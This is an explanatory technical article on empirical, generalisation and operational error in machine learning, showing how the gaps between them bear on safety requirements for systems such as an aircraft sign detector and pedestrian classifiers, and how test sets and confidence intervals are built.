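# Empirical, generalisation and operational error in machine learning, and why the gaps between them matter for safety

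## The three error rates and how they are defined

In machine learning, an error rate is the share of inputs on which a model gives a wrong answer. A model has more than one error rate because the share depends on which inputs are counted. Developers can count mistakes on the examples the model learned from, or on similar examples they held back until the model was ready. A third rate is the share of mistakes on the inputs the model receives once people put it to use, and this is often the highest. The difference between the rates is a nuisance in a film recommender, but in software that has to spot pedestrians from a moving car, the error rate in use affects how many people get hurt. Developers cannot determine that rate from their training and test data.

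These figures are simple to calculate, but the terminology is inconsistent. "Generalisation error", a standard term for how a model performs beyond its training data, has two meanings, and a model that is wrong nearly a third of the time can have a generalisation error of 1% under one of them.

### Classifiers, losses and samples

The simplest case is a *classifier*, a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one answer from a fixed list. The right answer for an input is its *label*. A *learning algorithm* takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates classification with CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and with the problem of judging from colour and softness whether a mango is good, given a record of mangoes the buyer has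 already tried. Classifying the recorded mangoes correctly is of little use by itself, because the buyer wants to know about the next one.

Scoring a classifier requires a *loss function*, a rule that turns each pair of answer and label into a number, with zero for a perfect answer. When the answers are numbers, the usual loss is the squared difference between answer and label; the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces it with a model that predicts house prices. For classifiers, the natural choice is the *zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average over a set of examples is the share of mistakes, usually quoted as a percentage. Mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post counts as much as mistaking a van for a lorry, so any weighting by harm has to be added separately.

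Write h for the classifier and ℓ for the loss, and take a sample of n labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The error of h on that sample is

R̂(h) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n examples.

Learning theorists call the fraction of a labelled sample that a model h gets wrong its *empirical error*, written R̂(h). If h makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 examples, R̂(h) is 2%. Anyone who has the model and the labelled sample can calculate it exactly.

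### Expected error

Nothing so far covers inputs outside the sample. For those, theorists assume a *distribution*, which gives every possible pair of input and label a probability of turning up. The *expected error* is the average loss with each pair weighted by its probability:

R(h) = Σ P(x, y) × ℓ(h(x), y), summed over all possible pairs.

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests picturing generalisation error as the error rate on an endless stream of new examples from the same source.

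*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains what the probability of an error means for a fixed model, using an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots of no-entry signs. A model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same image every time, so for any particular image it is either always right or always wrong. The randomness comes from which images the camera delivers. The probability that the model fails on the next image is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the images it gets wrong. For a two-class model under the zero-one loss, Pai proves that this failure probability equals the expected error. A safety engineer's "probability of failure per input" is then the same quantity as a learning theorist's "expected error", provided both are defined over the same distribution of inputs.

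A model's expected error depends on the distribution of its inputs. Suppose a sign detector misses 1% of signs by day and 9% by night. If half of all signs appear at night, its expected error is 5%. If only one in ten does, the same detector's expected error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.8%. An expected error quoted without its distribution is therefore incomplete.

### What developers can estimate, and from which data

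Nobody can compute R(h) for a real problem, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible input or having an endless stream of examples. Developers have to estimate R(h) from a finite sample, which requires an assumption about how the sample relates to the distribution.

The usual assumption is that the examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Independence means that one draw has no bearing on the next, which is false of consecutive video frames. Identical distribution means that every draw comes from the same source, so the assumption fails if the training photographs come from one city and the car drives in another. Learning theory applies the assumption to new inputs as well as training data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues remark that this amounts to a substantial claim about the "uniformity of nature". It is hard to do without some assumption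 of this kind, because if the training examples come from a distribution P and the new ones from another distribution Q, success on P is a reason to expect success on Q only given a further claim about how P and Q are related.

Even with i.i.d. data, a model's error on its training examples is a biased estimate of its expected error, and usually too low, because the algorithm chose the model for doing well on those examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with a student, Elephantine Ellie, who prepares for an exam by memorising the answers to every past paper. She scores 100% on recycled questions but may freeze on new ones, while a classmate with a poor memory who is good at spotting patterns gets 90% on either. Error on examples the algorithm never used avoids this bias because the classifier is already fixed when it is tested. Finding its error rate is then ordinary estimation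 of an average, with uncertainty that shrinks as the sample grows.

Developers therefore divide their labelled data before they begin. They fit the model on the *training set*. They use the *validation set* to choose among versions of the model, including versions with different values for settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). They leave the *test set* untouched until they have made all these choices. If they chose the version with the best test score, they would favour versions that happened to do well on those particular examples, and they would have no unused data left to detect this.

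In practice, researchers do not always keep the validation and test sets separate. The accuracies printed in the textbook are, by its own account, validation accuracies, measured without a true test set. Most researchers using ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, have developed and tested their models on the same validation set, so *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for that dataset. A figure reported as "test error" may therefore have been used to choose the model, so it is worth checking.

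Classical learning theory justifies estimating expected error from training error alone, without held-out data, for simple enough families of models. With enough data, every model in such a family has a training error close to its expected error. This guarantee does not extend to modern neural networks, because the classical bounds are vacuous for model families so large. These networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, as Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss at length, but a useless model can also have a training error of zero.

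### The distinction drawn for autonomous vehicles

Engineers who must argue that a car is safe need a third quantity besides error on a sample and error over the distribution behind it. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, present the terms together while comparing machine learning with two automotive safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards from a system that has not malfunctioned but performs too poorly for the situation, which is how learned components typically cause hazards.

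The vehicle paper separates the following:

- *Empirical error* is the model's "prediction error rate" on "its target distribution".
- *Generalisation error* is the gap between the model's empirical error on the training set and on the test set.
- *Operational error* is the model's error rate in open-world deployment, which "could be higher than test set error rate". "Open-world" here means uncontrolled surroundings, where nobody has limited the inputs to the kinds that the developers collected.

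According to the paper, the last point holds because a shift in the inputs breaks the i.i.d. assumption between the training data and the data in use. Different probabilities, Q(x, y), replace P(x, y) in the formula for R(h), while the model stays the same.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) had earlier warned, in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, that even a perfectly accurate estimate of the true error may not match the error rate that a system experiences in operation, because the true error refers to an infinite set of samples and a vehicle meets only a finite number of inputs. That is correct, but a change of distribution is a more serious problem. Chance differences over a finite number of inputs tend to even out as the car drives further, but if it is driving in conditions that its test data left out, more driving will not bring the higher error rate down. Salay and colleagues come closer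 to this second problem when they note that nobody can guarantee that a training set is representative, and that even a representative one may contain few of the safety-critical cases, because such cases are often rare.

### The clash of terms

In the vehicle paper, "generalisation error" is the difference between two error rates. Many researchers use the term this way. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) opens with the same definition, the difference between training error and test error. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) approximates it by the absolute difference between training loss and test loss. According to *The Method of Gaps* (2024), authors often define generalisation error as the expected difference between the population error and the empirical risk, where "risk" is the theorists' word for average loss.

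Other sources, including Pai and *Dive into Deep Learning*, define generalisation error as the expected error itself, R(h). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a later survey that shares two authors with the vehicle paper, also uses this definition and gives "true error" as a synonym. A reader who assumes that the survey and the vehicle paper use the term in the same way will misread one of them.

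A model with 30% training error and 31% test error has a generalisation error of about 1% in the vehicle paper's sense and about 31% in the survey's. A reviewer who reads "generalisation error: 1%" in a safety document and assumes the survey's sense could approve a model that gets nearly a third of its answers wrong. A small gap between training and test error shows only that the training error is a fair guide to the expected error, and here both are high.

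"Generalisation gap" is a safer term, but its definition still varies. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as the difference in performance between seen and unseen examples, and notes that people sometimes call it "generalisation error" or "excess risk". Pai subtracts the training error from the expected error, so the gap is usually positive. *Dive into Deep Learning* subtracts the other way round, and Sterkenburg and colleagues take the absolute value. Recht and colleagues use the term for the chance difference between the error on a fresh test set and the error over the distribution that the set came from, a difference that would exist even without any training.

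"Empirical error" has a smaller problem. The vehicle paper defines it over a target distribution, which is not a sample, so the definition read literally describes an expected error. But the next sentence refers to the empirical error on the training and test sets, which is the ordinary usage, so the first wording looks like a slip. The survey gives the standard definition, the mean error on a finite set of data points. This definition doesn't specify which set, and the survey itself uses the term for error on the test set.

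From here on, the terms have these meanings:

- *Training error* is the share of mistakes on the examples that the model learned from. Where an author writes "empirical error" and names no other sample, this is normally what is meant.
- *Test error* is the share of mistakes on held-out labelled examples that played no part in training.
- *Expected error* is the average error over the whole distribution that the data come from.
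- *Generalisation gap* is expected error minus training error. Test error minus training error is the estimate of it.
- *Operational error* is the error rate on the inputs that the system meets in use.
- *Deployment gap* is operational error minus test error. It can be negative, as it would be for the sign detector above if half of the test signs were night-time ones but only a tenth of the signs in use.

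The survey defines *distributional error* as the increase in expected error when the i.i.d. assumption fails. The deployment gap is a closely related but broader and cruder measure, since it is the whole difference between the score before release and the error rate afterwards, whatever the cause.

### How the errors add up

With the gap estimated from the test set, the quantities fit together in one line:

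operational error = training error + generalisation gap + deployment gap

The equation holds for any model, with or without i.i.d. data, because the test error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The equation is useful for showing where mistakes are first detected.

A hypothetical classifier sorts road scenes by whether they contain a pedestrian. It makes 200 mistakes on its 10,000 training scenes and 100 on 2,000 test scenes. After release, people check 5,000 randomly chosen scenes from the cars' cameras and find 650 mistakes.

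| Quantity | Value | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2% | Training set |
| Test error | 5% | Test set |
| Generalisation gap | 3 points | Training set and test set |
| Operational error | 13% | Sample of scenes from use |
| Deployment gap | 8 points | Test set and sample of scenes from use |

The 13% error on the road is made up of 2 points that a developer can measure on the training set, 3 more that appear on the test set, and a further 8 that appear only in use. Measuring those 8 points, which are well over half the total, requires labelled data from the road or a very good substitute for it. A bigger test set from the old source would only estimate the 5% more precisely. With enough unlabelled camera footage, an engineer might notice that the scenes look different from the test scenes, but couldn't count the model's mistakes without labels.

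Pai deals with the last term by requiring the training and test data to come from a representative distribution. If they do, the test error directly estimates the probability of failure in use, and the deployment gap is zero apart from chance. In the invented case, the requirement evidently did not hold, perhaps because the cars encountered weather or streets that were missing from the test set.

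In the vehicle paper, Mohseni and colleagues describe the "safety margin" as the difference between a model's performance on the training set and its operational performance in the open world. For the road-scene classifier, this is the sum of the two gaps, 13 − 2 = 11 points. They borrow the term from general engineering, where a margin is spare capacity, such as the load a bridge can bear beyond what anyone expects to put on it. The term is awkward here because an engineer wants a bridge's margin to be large, whereas this difference ought to be small, and yet the paper proposes robustness techniques to "improve" it. The later survey by Mohseni and colleagues puts techniques of this sort under "enhancing performance and robustness", which is clearer. The measure also hides the size of each gap, which matters in practice because 11 points could be 3 and 8 or 10 and 1, and those need different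 repairs. If the gaps are 10 and 1, the model has fitted its training set too closely, and more training data of the same kind would probably help. If they are 3 and 8, most of the shortfall appears only on the road, and more of the same data may do very little.

Even the split into 3 and 8 depends on an unbiased test score. Suppose the developers had tuned the classifier on the test set, and its expected error on scenes of that kind was really 7%. The true generalisation gap would then be 5 points and the true deployment gap 6. The total would still be 13, but the measured split would wrongly attribute two points of the generalisation gap to a changed environment. Recht and colleagues faced this difficulty when image classifiers did worse on newly collected test sets than on the originals. They divided the difference into an *adaptivity gap*, from tuning on the old test set, a *distribution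 gap*, from differences between the old and new images, and random sampling error. They could bound the sampling error from the size of the test sets, but they saw no clear way to separate the other two for a single model, so they had to compare many models from a decade of research.

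## Working out how much error a safety-critical system can tolerate

An operational error of 13% might be acceptable in one system and disastrous in another, depending on what a mistake leads to and how much harm people are willing to accept. Safety engineers therefore start with the harmful event, decide how often it may happen, and trace its causes back through the system to set a limit on how often the model may be wrong.

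How often a safety-critical system may make errors is only partly a technical question. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines *tolerable risk* as the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, where risk depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is. According to the report, engineers, companies, regulators and the public must settle this level together, and the same aircraft can have one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, observe that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

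Aviation regulators express the judgement in numbers. A *safety objective* is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event, per flight, hour, mile or demand, and it is lower for events with worse consequences. For an event of "minor" severity, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, US guidance for small aeroplanes allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate

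Pai's sign detector for taxiing aircraft shows how an objective of this kind becomes a limit on a model's error. The detector alerts the crew to no-entry signs, which they should be looking for anyway, so the alert is a backup for distracted pilots. For that reason, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) rated its loss or malfunction as minor in an earlier safety assessment, and Pai keeps their figures.

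An alert can fail to appear because of the detector, the cockpit warning system, the braking controller or other hardware. Engineers divide the allowance among these parts with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the component failures that could cause it. The detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Dmitriev and colleagues halved this, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two no-entry signs. The objective is therefore at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, each of which is one approach to a sign.

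The objective is defined for whole signs, but the detector checks one image at a time. It receives 12 images during each approach, and each result is a hit if it finds the sign or a miss if it does not. The system confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 results are hits, in any order, so it fails to confirm a sign only if there are at least 7 misses.

Write p for the probability that the detector misses the sign in a single image. If every image has the same p, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely, the number of misses follows the *binomial distribution*, the same one that governs the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

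P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. Pai sets the sum equal to 0.0002 and solves for p, which comes to about 0.124. This is the highest miss rate per image that the objective allows. It applies to the whole distribution of inputs, so it is a limit on the detector's expected error. A test can only estimate that error, so he sets a stricter limit for the test, allowing the detector to miss the sign in at most 10% of held-out images. The gap between 0.10 and 0.124 allows for sampling error and determines how many test images he asks for.

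The system has to catch 99.98% of signs, but the network only has to find the sign in 90% of images, because the counting rule allows up to six misses. If the system needed seven hits to confirm a sign, the tolerable miss rate would drop to between 0.08 and 0.09, and if it needed only five, the rate would rise to between 0.17 and 0.18. However, a looser rule could lead the system to confirm more signs that are not there. Pai leaves out such false alarms by assuming that the scene contains nothing that resembles a no-entry sign, and he concedes that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

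The tolerable error rate also depends on the choice of formula. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare, and calculated a tolerable miss rate of 0.19 with a five-hit rule. For the same miss rate and rule, the binomial formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

One of Pai's secondary requirements limits the share of misses in a sequence of 12 images to 0.187, which is the average share for a detector with a 10% miss rate plus one standard deviation. A detector that met every other requirement, with independent errors and a miss rate of exactly 10%, would still exceed that limit in about one sequence in nine. The limit makes sense as a typical value, but not as a requirement for every sequence.

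### The effect of a deployment gap

All this assumes that the test images represent the images the system receives in use. The figures below come from putting other miss rates into Pai's formula, with the same 12 images and six-hit rule, and are not in his paper.

| Miss rate per image | Missed signs per operation | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 1/400 |
| 0.10 | 0.00005 | a quarter |
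| 0.124 | 0.0002 | equal |
| 0.15 | 0.00067 | over 3 times |
| 0.20 | 0.0039 | about 20 times |

Suppose the detector misses 10% of images in the test and 20% in use. Its image error has only doubled, but it misses about 78 times as many signs, roughly 20 times the rate the objective allows. The increase is so large because the detector loses a sign only when it misses at least seven images. Doubling the probability of each miss multiplies the probability of seven misses by 2⁷, or 128. The other five images are now less likely to be hits, which reduces the multiplier to about 71. Including sequences with eight or more misses raises it to 78.

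A detector that only just passes the test can therefore tolerate a deployment gap of 2.4 percentage points. The rule that made the requirement so lenient also makes the system very sensitive to any error beyond it. The same sensitivity helps developers who aim for a lower error. A detector with 5% test error could double its error in use and still miss only a quarter as many signs as the objective allows. Developers who are unsure how closely their test images resemble the airports where the aircraft will taxi have good reason to require a test error much lower than 10%.

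### Errors that come together

The binomial formula applies only if the detector's errors on different images are independent, and errors on consecutive video frames are not. The detector has to work from 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of about 15 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the 3 seconds that Pai allows for the pilot's reaction, and it needs another 20 metres or so to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the 12 images. They show the same sign in the same light through the same lens, so whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

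In the worst case, the 12 images either all fail, because of fog or a dirty lens, or all succeed, in good conditions. Twelve images then carry no more information than one, so the rate of missed signs equals the miss rate per image. If that rate is 0.10, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective and about 2,000 times the rate given by the binomial formula.

A much milder dependence is enough to violate the objective. Suppose that a dirty lens blinds the detector throughout the approach in 1% of operations, and that in the other 99% it misses each image independently with probability 9.1%. The overall miss rate is 10%, so the detector passes the test on images, but it misses just over 1% of signs, about 50 times the objective. Even one blind approach in 5,000 would account for all the misses the objective allows, while raising the average miss rate by about 0.02 percentage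 points, which a test on separately chosen images would have almost no chance of detecting.

Dependence between errors can also help the system. A detector that always misses the sign in the four most distant images, and always finds it in the other eight, has a miss rate of 33% per image but still detects every sign. When errors depend on each other, a 10% miss rate per image is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the objective.

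Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so the detector's answers are identically distributed but not independent, and the condition for the binomial formula does not hold. He argues that he uses the formula only to set requirements, which he says satisfy the objective "by construction". To verify the finished detector, a developer must use realistic, correlated data and may not use the formula instead. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, one that is systematically wrong. In his view, this makes the requirements the minimum that the objective demands.

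The instruction about verification is sound, and it matters a lot whether the developer follows it. Pai's requirements include the limit itself, 2 missed signs in 10,000 operations. Testing that limit directly on whole recorded approaches would expose the dirty lens, although it would take a great many approaches. The rest of the defence is weaker, because the requirements satisfy the objective by construction only if the errors are independent. The detector with the dirty lens has an average miss rate of 10% but is far worse than one with random errors, so a developer who tests single images and reports 10% has not shown that the system meets its objective.

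Pai would presumably exclude the dirty lens, since he assumes a camera that works normally, but that assumption doesn't exclude fog, which is a condition of the airport. He proposes that developers include abnormal and extreme inputs in the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system should work, so that the limit of 0.124 also covers failures on those inputs. That would give foggy images their proper weight in the average, but the average would still not show whether the misses come one at a time or twelve together.

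### Failure on demand and backup channels

For a system that acts only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, safety engineers use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) points out that for a classifier this is the expected error under the zero-one loss, as long as the input probabilities come from the *operational profile*, a description of which inputs occur in use and how often. For systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, engineers use failures per hour instead.

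The equivalence also depends on using the right unit. For the aircraft system, a demand is an approach to a sign, so the relevant limit is 0.0002 per sign, while the network's own limit is 0.124 per image.

When a component is not reliable enough, engineers often add a second one that can do the job if the first fails, but correlated errors limit the benefit. Suppose two detectors each fail on 1% of demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If instead all the failures occur on the hardest tenth of demands, where each detector independently fails 10% of the time, each still fails on 1% of demands overall, but both fail together on 1 in 1,000, ten times as often. Zhao and colleagues mention this effect of "hard" demands and regard deriving a requirement for each component from the requirement for the pair as an open problem. The same demands might well be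 hard for two neural networks trained on similar data.

The same caution applies to any very low error rate calculated from a voting rule. The National Academies committee compares a 5% error rate, which it calls excellent on ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. It concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot reach those rates. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an error rate per image and the second is a failure rate for a whole subsystem. If errors were independent across images, the 12-image rule would turn a miss rate of 2% per image into fewer than one missed sign in a billion. But fog would cause errors in many images at once, so the committee's pessimism seems justified despite the rough comparison.

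### Why average error is not risk

A limit on missed signs makes sense because one missed no-entry sign is about as bad as another. In most applications, though, some mistakes do far more harm than others, and the worst ones may be concentrated in rare situations. Training tends to make this worse because, as the National Academies committee explains, learning methods achieve low overall error partly by performing worse on rare cases in order to perform better on common ones.

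Suppose that 1% of road scenes contain a child stepping out between parked cars. One model is wrong on 3% of ordinary scenes and 10% of scenes with a child, for an average error of 3.07%. A second model is wrong on 2% of ordinary scenes and 50% of scenes with a child, for an average error of 2.48%. A developer who compares only the averages will choose the second model. But if a mistake in a scene with a child does a hundred times as much harm as a mistake in an ordinary scene, the second model does about four times as much harm in total.

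The committee proposes dividing the system's operating conditions into scenarios, setting a lower error limit where mistakes do more harm, and checking each scenario separately. Developers can train for this with *cost-sensitive learning*, which gives some mistakes more weight than others in the loss. The committee says that today's learned components do not meet safety-critical standards, because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events. The committee's proposal works only for scenarios that somebody has thought of, though, and the committee also says that systems on open roads will encounter novel objects and vehicles.

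The amount of harm also depends on *exposure*, the number of times people use the system:

expected failures = failure rate × number of uses.

A fleet that approaches ten million no-entry signs a year will miss about 500 of them at a rate of 0.00005 missed signs per operation, and about 39,000 at a rate of 0.0039. An airline that fits the detector to ten times as many aircraft gets ten times as many failures from the same model. An objective per flight or per hour limits the risk to each traveller but not the total number of failures, so a system that was tolerable in a small trial may need a lower error rate before it goes into every aircraft.

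A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that benchmarks miss this when they pose each prompt only once or a few times. Broadwater found that models with similar scores on such a test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe answer, and the answers are independent, 1,000 repetitions have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that it may understate the uncertainty. The study counts both gibberish and harmful answers as failures, so its failure rates don't measure how much damage results.

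Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, made the general argument against relying on averages, and he and Alemzadeh developed it later the same year. They conclude that *empirical risk minimisation*, the standard training principle of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, is "not always a sufficient objective" when safety matters. They define safety as reducing both the expected harm and the *epistemic uncertainty* about harmful outcomes, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. An average can capture the expected harm if the probabilities of the outcomes are available, but it cannot account for the possibility that those probabilities are wrong.

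They give several reasons why minimising the average may not be enough:

- The loss compares the model's answer with the label and ignores the input, although the same mistake may be harmless in one situation and fatal in another.
- The training examples may come from a different distribution than the inputs in use, and sometimes nobody can find out which distribution they came from.
- Even a sample from the right distribution may contain nothing from its rarer regions, and there the model's answers depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning method.
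- A system meets only a finite number of inputs, so its actual losses may be well above the expected ones. Varshney remarks that for a diagnostic model used on a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average.

The first objection is to the usual loss function, and developers can answer it while still using averages. If they weight each mistake by the harm it does in its situation, the average loss becomes the expected harm, which is what Varshney and Alemzadeh mean by risk. No weighting can answer the second and third objections, because the missing information is about the inputs. The last is the least convincing objection to averages, since a small number of uses makes the outcome less predictable but no worse on average.

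Focusing on average error has advantages. Training minimises an explicit loss, so it automatically reduces the probability of harmful mistakes. Varshney and Alemzadeh count this as an advantage over other kinds of engineering, which don't always do the same. Varshney also identifies a large class of applications, "Type B", in which only the average matters. For example, a streaming service that chooses how much to compress a video makes a huge number of decisions, has plenty of data, and hurts nobody when it gets one wrong. In his "Type A" applications, which include medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, each mistake can do serious damage and the data may not represent the people affected. A self-driving car doesn't fit well into either class, because it makes a huge number of decisions and some of its mistakes kill people.

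A safety objective is a limit on the average probability of a harmful event, so the dispute is mainly about what to average rather than whether to average. The error that training minimises usually counts mistakes equally over whatever examples the developers collected, whereas a safety objective concerns particular harmful events under the conditions of actual use.

### What the design standards require

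Safety standards mostly do not state how much error a model may have, partly because engineers have traditionally avoided giving software a failure probability. Hardware wears out at random, but a program with a bug fails every time the same circumstances arise. The aviation guidelines for conventional software therefore require a more rigorous development process as the consequences of failure get worse, and Pai notes that they deliberately avoid any concept of software failure probability. Quantitative objectives apply only to the hardware.

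IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, follows the same approach. It assigns each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, with level 4 for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, note that the standard's software part does not require engineers to quantify failure probabilities. Another part offers optional guidance on estimating them from the operating history of exactly the same software, but a newly trained model has no such history.

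Kaindl and Kramer want a stricter rule for machine learning than for ordinary software. A learned classifier will always make some mistakes, so they propose that engineers calculate an upper bound on its expected error, use it in the hazard analysis of the whole system, and compare the result with the *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest acceptable frequency of the hazard. If the bound is too high, the developers collect more data and train again. The proposal resembles Pai's derivation but works in the opposite direction, from the component up to the system. It was not ready for use in 2020 because, as they acknowledge, the available bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured error.

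The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The catalogue entry for IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third edition of the software part, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 for its publication. The listed changes include a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems", but they don't mention machine learning by name or any limit on a model's error. The new edition of the hardware part will introduce requirements on common cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once, as happens in software with the fogged-in detector.

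For cars, ISO 21448:2022, which replaced the provisional ISO/PAS 21448, covers systems that perform too poorly without malfunctioning, as well as foreseeable misuse. Engineers who apply it set *validation targets*, the evidence they need before they accept the system's performance as safe. Pai reviewed published targets for pedestrian detection and found reasons for the choice of metrics and values, but little explanation of how the numbers follow from a safety objective. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, deals more directly with learned components. Its scope includes the risk from inadequate outputs, as well as systematic errors and hardware faults.

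European aviation rules for AI are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover systems that assist people and systems that collaborate with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to the different branches of aviation. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says it expects evidence that the system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, that the data are representative, and that there is a "clear link to the aviation safety assessment". The paper also includes a duty to monitor performance.

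Pai, writing before the 2025 proposal appeared, found that link missing from the agency's March 2024 guidance. The guidance did not explain how to get from a safety objective to a valid performance requirement, which metrics to use, or what values to accept. Parts of his work have informed two industry committees, EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, whose guidelines for machine learning in aircraft were still unpublished when he wrote.

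## Measuring training error and test error

Pai requires the sign detector to miss at most 10% of held-out images, below the 12.4% that the safety objective allows. To show that a detector passes, a developer must decide which examples to hold back, how many to collect, and how much chance variation to allow for. A mistake in any of these decisions can make an unsafe detector appear to pass.

### Dividing the data

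The simplest way to divide labelled data is to assign examples to the training, validation and test sets at random. This works if the examples are independent, but often they aren't. A hospital may hold ten X-rays of one patient, and a car records thousands of frames on one drive. If a random split puts seven of the patient's X-rays in the training set and three in the test set, the model can get those three right by using features specific to that patient. The test error will then underestimate the error on new patients.

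Developers avoid this by keeping related examples together, and the right grouping depends on what will be new when people use the system:

- *By patient*, if the system will diagnose people who contributed no data.
- *By site*, if it will go to hospitals or airports that contributed no data. This usually keeps patients together as well.
- *By vehicle*, if it will run on vehicles whose cameras and mountings differ from those that collected the data.
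- *By time*, if conditions change. Developers train on the older data and test on the most recent.

The grouping is easy to get wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Each original question has several templates of different difficulty. Qiu first divided the templates at random within each difficulty level, so that no template fell on both sides of the split. Nearly all the original questions on the smaller side still appeared on the larger one in easier or harder versions. Qiu then repeated the split by original question, and the main results barely changed. However, Qiu was only estimating how much scores vary and had not trained a model, which would have had more opportunity to benefit from the overlap.

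Once the groups are settled, the procedure is short:

1. Fit the candidate models on the training set.
2. Choose among them on the validation set, including the threshold at which the model raises an alert.
3. Write down the metric and the pass mark.
4. Run the chosen model on the test set once.
5. Report training error and test error, the number of examples and groups behind each, an interval, and the same figures for each important subgroup.

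Developers should calculate training error by running the finished model over the training set again. The figure that software displays during training is an average over earlier versions of the model, and it is often measured on deliberately distorted data, such as randomly cropped images.

### When cross-validation helps

A single split into training and test sets is wasteful when data is scarce. With 200 patients, a test set of 40 gives a very imprecise error rate. In five-fold *cross-validation*, developers divide the patients into five groups of 40, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group. The error estimate then uses all 200 patients, each tested with a model that was not trained on their data.

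Five-fold cross-validation on 200 patients gives the average error of five models, each trained on 160 patients. Nobody has tested the final model, which is trained on all 200, but it will probably do slightly better. Any two of the five training sets share 120 patients, so the five error rates are not independent, and an interval that treats them as independent is usually too narrow. If developers use cross-validation to pick the best of many versions, the chosen version's score is too optimistic, so they need a separate test set or a further round of cross-validation inside each training portion.

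Cross-validation suits small datasets and models that train quickly. For a large network that takes weeks to train, using one held-out set requires much less computation. A safety assessment must be based on evidence about the exact model that goes into the aircraft, which is a good reason to prefer a held-out set whenever there is enough data.

### Intervals and subgroups

The hypothetical road-scene classifier made 100 mistakes on 2,000 test scenes, so its test error is 5%. Another 2,000 scenes from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that gives a range containing the true error rate in 95% of repeated samples.

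The textbook method, the *Wald interval*, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of examples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compared methods in simulations and found this one among the least accurate for the small samples and high scores common in text classification. The *Wilson interval* does better. Its centre lies slightly closer to one half, as though the tester had added about four examples, half of them right and half wrong.

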